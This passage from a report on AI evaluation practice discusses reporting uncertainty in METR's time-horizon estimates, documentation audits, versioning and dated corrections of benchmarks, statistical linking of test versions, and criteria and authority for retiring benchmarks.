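The uncertainty entry should also state what the interval leaves out. METR calculated its interval by repeatedly drawing new samples from its data, so the interval reflects the chance that the suite happened to contain unusually easy or hard tasks, but not METR's choices about how to calculate human times. Thomas Kwa estimates that an ordinary average of those times would be about 25% higher than METR's geometric mean. If every task became 25% longer, the same successes and failures would give a horizon of about six hours. Counting failed human attempts as evidence that a task takes longer would raise the figure further. Neither choice would be wrong, but readers comparing horizons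 from different groups need to know which choices each group made.

People had already made several of the unsupported claims when Kwa wrote his note, and he listed them. An organisation that regularly publishes the same kind of result can write this entry from its own corrections.

Almost nobody will copy a table of nine rows into an article, so the number also needs a sentence that can travel with it:

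> In January 2026, METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 fails about half the time on self-contained software tasks that take skilled newcomers 4 hours 49 minutes (95% range 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes).

The sentence attaches the hours to people, so it is hard to misread them as the time the model can work alone. A writer can't drop the failure rate without rewriting the sentence, because it is in the main verb. If an editor cuts everything after the comma, the summary is still fair, but it looks far too precise. For readers who won't see the range, "about five hours" would be better than the exact figure.

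The sentence leaves out the automatic scoring, the choice of average and most of the unsupported claims, which is acceptable as long as it links to the full statement. Writers who repeat even this version will probably drop some details, since four out of five news stories omitted an explicit caveat in the trial with health press releases.

### Whether people complete and use these records

Reuel and colleagues checked the Evaluation Cards database, which held about 102,000 results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks, for the minimum details needed to repeat each test. For ordinary benchmarks, these were the maximum output length and the temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are. Of 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and metric, 96.5% lacked at least one required detail. Tests of AI agents also needed a plan and limits for the run, and both were missing in every case.

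The database had reports from both developers and outsiders for 180 pairs of a model and a benchmark. The developers' reports contained none of the basic details, and the outsiders' contained 16.6% of them on average. These omissions matter because different organisations often get different scores. In 94 of the 181 cases where several organisations reported the same metric, their scores differed by more than the 5% threshold that Reuel and colleagues set.

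However, the audit covers only what reached the database, much of it from leaderboards and standard testing software, so it may miss details published in a company's system card. Documentation of the benchmarks themselves looks even thinner, with a median completeness of 10.7%, or three of 28 fields. But only 211 of the 635 benchmarks had a matching card from the project that supplies most of this information. The median benchmark therefore probably had no matching card, so the figure is a poor measure of how complete cards are once written.

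One field, for whether a model or benchmark was still maintained, deprecated or replaced, depended entirely on developers volunteering the information, and it was empty throughout. The field was new, so this is weak evidence that developers would refuse to fill it in, but it does show that creating a field isn't enough to get the information.

Company reports on dangerous capabilities may be better, since companies write them to be scrutinized. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compares three reports from spring 2025 with the STREAM standard. All three predate the standard, so the comparison can't show whether companies have followed it.

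There is less evidence on whether the records help readers. Sokol and colleagues interviewed ten people who use benchmarks, eight of them doctoral students or postdoctoral researchers, and showed them a sample card. Most thought such cards would help them choose and understand benchmarks. More than half wanted an example question and answer, which the template lacked but STREAM includes. Adding one is probably the easiest way to improve a card, because a real question can correct a misunderstanding of a test faster than a definition can.

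The same researchers had GPT-4o mini draft 100 cards from published papers and asked the papers' authors to check them. Of the 25 authors who replied, ten found everything correct or wanted only minor clarifications. Sokol and colleagues count this as broad confirmation of the cards' accuracy, and most of the authors liked the format. But ten out of 25 is also a reason to have someone who knows the benchmark read such drafts before they are published.

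Reuel and colleagues interviewed 12 people, including policy staff, for *Evaluation Cards*, and one praised how much time the system saved. That is encouraging, but it doesn't show that readers draw the right conclusions from a card. Dhar and colleagues suggest giving people short and detailed versions of a report, then checking whether they can find the test conditions and recognise unsupported claims. Until someone runs such an experiment, the case for scope statements depends mostly on the misreadings they would have contradicted and on evidence from health news that wording at the source can matter.

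### Burden, boilerplate and unforeseen uses

Developers often write their reports in a hurry before a release, and another form adds to their work. Reuel and colleagues write that filling in new forms by hand duplicates work and that people haven't widely adopted this kind of documentation. Their software extracts what it can from existing sources and leaves the other fields blank.

Some items take much more work than others. Whoever ran a test already knows the model version, the prompt and the budget, so recording them takes little effort. A human baseline can take thousands of hours of skilled work, but a report without one needs only a sentence noting its absence. Raman and colleagues argue that checking assumptions is practical too, because a few samples of real conversations are enough to test some of them. This is convincing for assumptions about how patients word their questions,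 but less so for assumptions about what patients do afterwards, which may require a trial. A scope statement only has to list those as untested, and whoever wants to rely on them is responsible for testing them.

Boilerplate is a more serious problem, and the sample cards by Sokol and colleagues already contain some. For BBQ, the test of social bias, the entry under "Out-of-Scope Uses" is "Deploying models without addressing biases", which is sensible advice about models rather than a misuse of the benchmark. Google DeepMind did misuse BBQ by reporting results on the unambiguous questions as a safety metric, and the card contains no warning against this. It would have been useful to note there that accuracy on the unambiguous questions is included for comparison and doesn't measure bias.

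Automatic drafting may make this worse, since a language model can fill any field with something plausible. Authors can check whether each entry would fit another benchmark's card equally well. If it would, they should replace it with a specific mistaken claim or leave the field empty, because a vague entry makes the field look finished when something is missing.

No author can foresee every later use of a benchmark. SWE-bench's creators could hardly have known that OpenAI would use it to track risk, or that companies would advertise scores on it. Raman and colleagues argue that designers don't need to foresee these uses, because they can record facts about the test, and anyone with a new use can check those facts against that use.

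SWE-bench's creators knew in 2023 that the projects' developers had written each task's tests with one particular fix in mind. A report could have recorded this and warned that the tests might reject other correct fixes. That warning would have applied to every later use of the benchmark. It would have given OpenAI a reason to check the tests in SWE-bench Pro before recommending it, although it wouldn't have shown how many tasks were faulty.

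## Keeping the record current through versions, corrections and retirement

In January 2026, version 1.1 of METR's task suite raised the estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 from 4 hours 49 minutes to 5 hours 20 minutes. The two figures describe the same model on different sets of tasks, so neither was a mistake. In March, METR corrected an error in its calculation, which changed its estimates again. A reader who finds an old figure needs to know whether it was wrong or just belongs to an older version, so somebody has to keep updating the record after publication.

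### Version numbers and permanent identifiers

The name of a test often isn't enough to identify it. Longjohn, Kelly and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmark Data Repositories for Better Benchmarking*, give the example of Iris, a set of flower measurements that many researchers use to test classification programs. After years of use, several versions turned out to be in circulation, with different measurements for some of the same flowers, so published results on Iris may not be comparable. Longjohn and colleagues want dataset repositories to assign a new version number whenever a file changes and to explain the change. They also recommend permanent identifiers such as DOIs, which still lead to a dataset after its web address changes.

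Without such identifiers, even specialists can't always tell which data a paper used. Peng, Mathur and Narayanan (2021), in *Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship*, studied 946 papers that cited three collections of images of faces and people, or material derived from them. None of the 38 datasets they checked had a DOI or other stable identifier. For 42 of 446 citations, they couldn't work out which dataset the writers meant.

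San Joaquin, Gipiškis and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Deprecating Benchmarks* that when a score has no version number, readers should assume that any test run before a benchmark changed used the previous version. This works for tests run before the change but not for later ones, because a developer may keep using the old version for months. The version number therefore has to appear next to the score.

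A benchmark's grader is often another AI model, and changing its version can change the ranking. A record that gives the version of the questions but identifies the grader only as "Gemma" is therefore incomplete. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) compares how old and new versions of three AI graders rank the same material. Two runs of the same Gemma version had a rank correlation of 0.70 for the old version and 0.82 for the new one, but the correlation between the two versions was only 0.51. Qwen and Mistral also showed lower agreement between versions than between runs of the same version.

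### Dated corrections

METR's March correction shows how much detail a correction needs. METR's software had penalized steep curves, which made every fitted curve slightly too shallow. This made the 50% horizon too long for strong models and tended to make it too short for weak ones. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that recent models' horizons fell by up to 20% after the correction, while those of earlier models changed less. Multiplying every figure in an old chart by the same number would therefore not correct it.

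METR keeps a dated log of changes on its results page, which many groups don't. But the entry for 3 March mentions only a "regularization mistake that affected our measurements". METR explained the mistake, with the size and direction of its effect, in a separate post 17 days later. A better entry would have included the old value, the new value and the cause, because a person checking a copied figure may not find the post.

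The right note depends on what changed:

| Change | What to do with the old score | What to add |
|---|---|---|
| An error in the calculation | Replace it, but keep the wrong value visible | The cause, the date, and the old and new values |
| A new version of the tasks | Keep it under the old version number | Scores of systems measured on both versions, or a warning that no link exists |
| A new grader or computing setup | Keep it with the old protocol | Results for the same systems or answers under both protocols |
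| Retirement | Keep it with a notice | The uses that have ended and the claims the old score still supports |

A correction also needs to appear where people find the old data. Researchers test predictions of credit risk on a sample of customer records from a German bank, in which eight variables have wrong or mixed-up descriptions. According to Longjohn and colleagues, Groemping traced the data's origins and donated a corrected dataset in 2019 under a different name, South German Credit. But machine learning researchers have widely used the 1994 original.

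### Linking two versions of METR's test

A new version breaks a series of scores unless someone can relate it to the old one. Linking means putting scores from two versions on one scale by measuring the same systems on both. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) lists seven models with estimates on both versions:

| Model | Version 1.0 (minutes) | Version 1.1 (minutes) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 0314 | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |
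| GPT-4 1106 | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 | +7% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 | 101 | +18% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

Costa, whose equation for a benchmark score appeared at the start, published an audit of such links in August 2026. It fits a straight line to the logarithms of the horizons:

$$\log_2 h_{\text{new}} = \alpha + \beta \log_2 h_{\text{old}}$$

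If *β* is 1, the new version multiplies every horizon by the same factor. Costa found a slope *β* of 1.206 for seven systems, with a 95% interval from 1.021 to 1.390, so the factor was not constant. With that slope, a tenfold gap between two models on version 1.0 becomes sixteenfold on version 1.1.

The change also affects estimates of progress. For models released since 2023, METR calculates a doubling time of 165 days on version 1.0 and 131 days on version 1.1. The two sets of models overlap but aren't identical, and most of the difference in doubling time probably comes from the tasks.

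METR's seven systems are too few to describe the link well. Two are versions of GPT-4, and no model in the table has an old horizon between 9 and 56 minutes. Costa's method gives a slope of about 1.26 on the table's values. Costa's own figure is lower, which may reflect the correction METR made in March, after the table. Without the two versions of GPT-4, the slope from the table drops to about 1.03, almost a uniform shift.

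Costa left out one system at a time to test how much the result depended on each, and the slope stayed between 1.13 and 1.28. But leaving out one version of GPT-4 doesn't remove GPT-4's influence on the slope, because the other version is still in the data. The data show that the new tasks affected GPT-4 differently from later models. This isn't surprising, since GPT-4's horizon lies in the range where Nguyen and Fithian found that a task's length hardly affects its difficulty. The data aren't enough to derive a conversion formula for the models in between.

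### MMLU and MMLU-Pro

Costa's second comparison has another problem, which more systems wouldn't solve. MMLU-Pro is a harder successor to the general knowledge exam MMLU, with different questions, answer options and reasoning demands. For six systems measured on both, the slope depends on how one writes the scores:

| Scale | Costa's slope | Slope in the example below |
|---|---|---|
| Log-odds (logit) | 0.98 | 1.00 |
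| Probit, a similar scale based on the normal curve | 1.04 | 1.12 |
| Percentages | 1.31 | 1.73 |
| Logarithm of the percentage | 1.98 | 2.16 |

In the example, two imaginary models score 80% and 90% on an old test, so their odds of a right answer are 4 to 1 and 9 to 1. A new test divides both odds by *e*, about 2.72, which lowers the scores to 59.5% and 76.8%. The same answers give a slope of 1 on the log-odds scale, where both models moved down by exactly one unit, and a slope of 1.73 in percentages, where the gap grew from 10 points to 17.3.

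The log-odds scale is a natural choice for scores that can't go above 100%, but Costa accepts that this alone doesn't make it correct. Analysts have to state their scale, and they should preferably choose it before they see the result. Even a slope of 1 wouldn't show that MMLU and MMLU-Pro measure the same ability.

### A planned set of common systems

The uncertainty in the slope depends on more than the number of systems *n*:

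$$\mathrm{SE}(\beta) = \frac{\text{scatter around the line}}{\text{spread of the old scores} \times \sqrt{n-1}}$$

Costa calculates that, with the present scatter and spread, each comparison has about an 80% chance of detecting a slope that differs from 1 by 25%. For the same chance of detecting a 10% difference, METR's link would need about 31 common systems and the MMLU link about 23. The MMLU slope of 0.98 is weak evidence that the true slope is close to 1, because its interval runs from 0.79 to 1.16.

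According to the formula, doubling the spread of the old scores helps about as much as quadrupling the number of systems. Developers of a new version could therefore learn more by choosing weak, middling and strong models than by testing another ten leading ones. They also need models they can run again years later. METR left some models out of version 1.1 because they were no longer publicly available. Costa proposes a fixed panel of open-weight models, whose files anyone can store. METR had measured several such models in 2025, including DeepSeek-V3 and gpt-oss-120b, but none is among the seven with both values.

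A planned comparison should also change one thing at a time. METR switched to new testing software when it released version 1.1, so it ran five models on the old tasks with both the old and new software. The horizon for o3 fell from 94 to 78 minutes, while the horizon for Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 122 to 164 minutes. On the new tasks, three models had almost the same horizons with either software. METR could reasonably conclude that most of the change between versions came from the tasks and chance rather than the software.

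Developers can also link tests through shared questions. *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (2025) describes how exam designers repeat some questions in each edition and hold their estimated difficulty fixed. It finds that versions 1 and 2 of Hugging Face's leaderboard lack a common scale, although the one benchmark they partly share might provide it. METR is better placed to use this method because about 102 of its original 170 tasks seem to have stayed unchanged in version 1.1. In *Growing Pains*, Habba, Itzhak and colleagues use a similar method to add whole benchmarks over time.

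Shared questions can link two versions of a benchmark only if they remain equally hard. If the answers leak, newer models will do better on the repeated questions, making the new questions look harder than they are. Testing the same stored models on both versions avoids this problem, because a stored model doesn't learn from taking the first test. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025) calls this kind of linking particularly effective for language models, because every model can answer every question.

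*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) puts many benchmarks on one scale so that researchers can follow progress after individual tests saturate. This is useful for long trends, but a model's position on that scale gives less information about which tasks it can do than its original scores did.

Costa's audit is a small, single-author preprint that covers 62 selected systems, not every major release. Its method treats the old scores as exact, although METR's horizons certainly aren't. The audit is better evidence that current links are weak than for any particular slope.

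### Criteria for retiring a benchmark

Some tests need more than a new version. Deprecation is a public notice that people should stop using a benchmark, or part of it, for a stated purpose. San Joaquin and colleagues set out seven reasons for it and suggest remedies for most of them:

| Reason | Meaning | Suggested remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Saturation | Scores near the ceiling reveal little about further progress | Not specified |
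| Contamination | Models have memorised test data | Often partial: remove the leaked items or vary them |
| Statistical bias | An unbalanced test rewards a shortcut, such as always giving the commonest answer | Often partial: rebalance the items |
| Many annotation errors | The answer key or labels are often wrong | Partial or full, depending on how many |
| Task obsolescence | The task no longer matters or is effectively solved | Usually full |
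| Invalidated assumptions | The test simplifies the task in a way that no longer fits its use | Usually full |
| Semantic drift | The meaning of the task or its labels has changed | Not specified |

Their example of annotation errors is MMLU. Another group found errors in 57% of the virology questions it analysed, but estimated that only 6.49% of all MMLU questions had errors. Retiring only the virology section would be proportionate, because retiring the whole exam would discard many sound questions. They cite tests that hide one fact in a long document as an example of invalidated assumptions. Real searches usually require a model to find several facts and reason about them, so correcting a few items wouldn't fix these tests.

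They give no thresholds and want the criteria to develop through precedent, somewhat like case law. This is sensible for a first proposal, but it means two careful groups could apply the criteria to the same benchmark and disagree. A numerical trigger such as the saturation index would still require judgement, because its labels depend heavily on one setting. Akhtar and colleagues advise developers to write rules for revision and retirement when they design a benchmark, which is before anyone knows which company's model a decision would favour.

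The proposed process has three phases. In the assessment phase, reviewers regularly examine scores, published criticism and user feedback, and decide which parts of the benchmark are still valid. In the reporting phase, a report gives the reasons for the decision, the affected version, the timetable, alternatives and guidance on old results. In the notification phase, the notice goes to the places where people first found the benchmark, and directly to important users.

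San Joaquin and colleagues illustrate the report with a partly fictional notice for the original SWE-bench. The notice retires part of the benchmark and lets people keep using the remaining tasks with caution, but it also declares all historical results invalid for comparison. That declaration is too broad, because researchers who have kept the results for each task can drop the faulty tasks and recalculate the old scores. Even without those results, a very large gap between two models' scores under the same protocol may still be informative.

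The notice recommends switching to SWE-bench Verified and sets November 2025 as the effective date. Three months after that date, OpenAI stopped reporting Verified scores and recommended SWE-bench Pro, but it later retracted that recommendation. A recommendation to replace a benchmark therefore needs its own evidence, date and conditions for withdrawal, just as a score does.

### Withdrawn datasets that stayed in use

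Publishing a notice that a dataset has been retired doesn't guarantee that people will stop using it. Peng and colleagues studied two image collections that their creators took offline in April 2019 after criticism over privacy and consent. MS-Celeb-1M contained about 10 million pictures of people's faces, and DukeMTMC came from video of people on a university campus. In a 20% sample of the relevant papers, Peng and colleagues found 54 uses of MS-Celeb-1M or its derivatives in papers from 2020, and 73 uses of DukeMTMC or its derivatives.

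Some of those papers may describe work that began before the withdrawal, but the data were also still easy to get. Two file-sharing and archive sites still hosted the original MS-Celeb-1M. Other datasets contained images from both collections, and 20 software repositories offered models trained on MS-Celeb-1M. Much of the use in 2020 was through derivatives like these.

The creators hadn't clearly told people to stop using the datasets, either. Microsoft told a newspaper that it had removed MS-Celeb-1M "because the research challenge is over", which made the removal sound routine. A creator of DukeMTMC apologised for breaking research ethics rules, but not through an official channel for the dataset. Each team also deleted its dataset's official page, which was the best place for a warning. The licences disappeared with the pages, including a ban on redistributing MS-Celeb-1M.

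*An investigation of licensing of datasets for machine learning* (2023) found only four projects on GitHub still using MS-Celeb-1M in December 2022, compared with the 21 that Peng and colleagues had found earlier. The difference can't show that use fell by four-fifths, because the two groups searched differently, and the later search relied on what Google returned for the dataset's name.

These collections were withdrawn for ethical reasons, and many people used them to train models rather than compare them, so the rates can't be applied to a benchmark with faulty questions. The practical problem is similar, though, because copies of a benchmark and papers quoting its scores also remain after the original page changes. Longjohn and colleagues show a better notice for Tiny Images, another withdrawn collection. Its Papers With Code page stayed online with a warning not to use the dataset and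 an explanation that it contained offensive content.

### Who can retire a test

A benchmark's creators usually know its faults and can edit its main page. But they may want to protect their reputation, or may have moved to other work and stopped answering messages. AI companies have a different conflict of interest. San Joaquin and colleagues argue that these companies have little reason to drop tests that make their own models look good. A company can also gain from retiring a test on which a competitor scores highest.

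San Joaquin and colleagues would therefore let government agencies, industry groups and public-interest organisations also issue notices. Developers could appeal, and independent experts would review decisions. For the European Union, they propose that the AI Office, the European Commission body that oversees general-purpose AI models, keep a list of deprecated benchmarks for dangerous capabilities. The office would test models or consult experts before listing a benchmark. It would also notify national authorities and set a deadline for companies to update their documents. They base this role on the office's duties under the AI Act, but the list itself is their proposal.

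A regulator is well placed to decide which scores it will accept as evidence of safety, but it has a weaker claim to decide which benchmarks researchers may use for other purposes. San Joaquin and colleagues partly recognise this by asking for separate lists for different contexts and allowing authorised research on retired tests. But they also suggest that blocking access to models tested on deprecated benchmarks could speed up the benchmarks' retirement. This would penalise a company for publishing an extra result, even if it had also run better tests. Requiring a clear label next to the old score would address misleading claims without discouraging companies from publishing results.

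If each notice applies to a specific use, nobody needs authority over the benchmark as a whole. A leaderboard can stop ranking models on it, a regulator can reject it as proof of safety, and its creators can still offer it for teaching or research. Readers would need to see who issued each notice and for which use.

### Continuity and regression checks

Retiring a benchmark ends a series of results that may have taken years to build. Developers can reduce the loss by running the old and new tests on the same planned set of models before retirement, and the months between the announcement and the effective date are a good time to do this. If they wait until every model scores 99%, the old scores will have almost no spread, and the link between the two tests will be very uncertain. In that case, they can include older or smaller models that still make mistakes.

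Like the old safety scenarios, some saturated tests are worth keeping to catch regressions. They can be unusually good at this even though they no longer distinguish the best models. Spangher, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Chatbot Arena Estimate*, describe catching regressions as an important use of evaluation while developers fine-tune a model.

If a model's score on a 500-question test falls from 99% to 96%, its mistakes rise from 5 to 20. Assuming the two runs are independent, the standard error of the difference is about one percentage point, so chance is an unlikely explanation. If another model falls from 50% to 47%, the standard error is about 3.2 points, and the drop could easily be noise. The first model's drop is a clear reason to look for damage, even though the test had long been useless for ranking the leading models.

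A stable score is less informative than a falling one, especially if the model has memorised the answers, because the model may keep repeating them after the underlying skill has got worse. If a benchmark no longer ranks leading models, its notice could say so and add that a fall in score calls for investigation, but that an unchanged score doesn't rule out a loss of ability.
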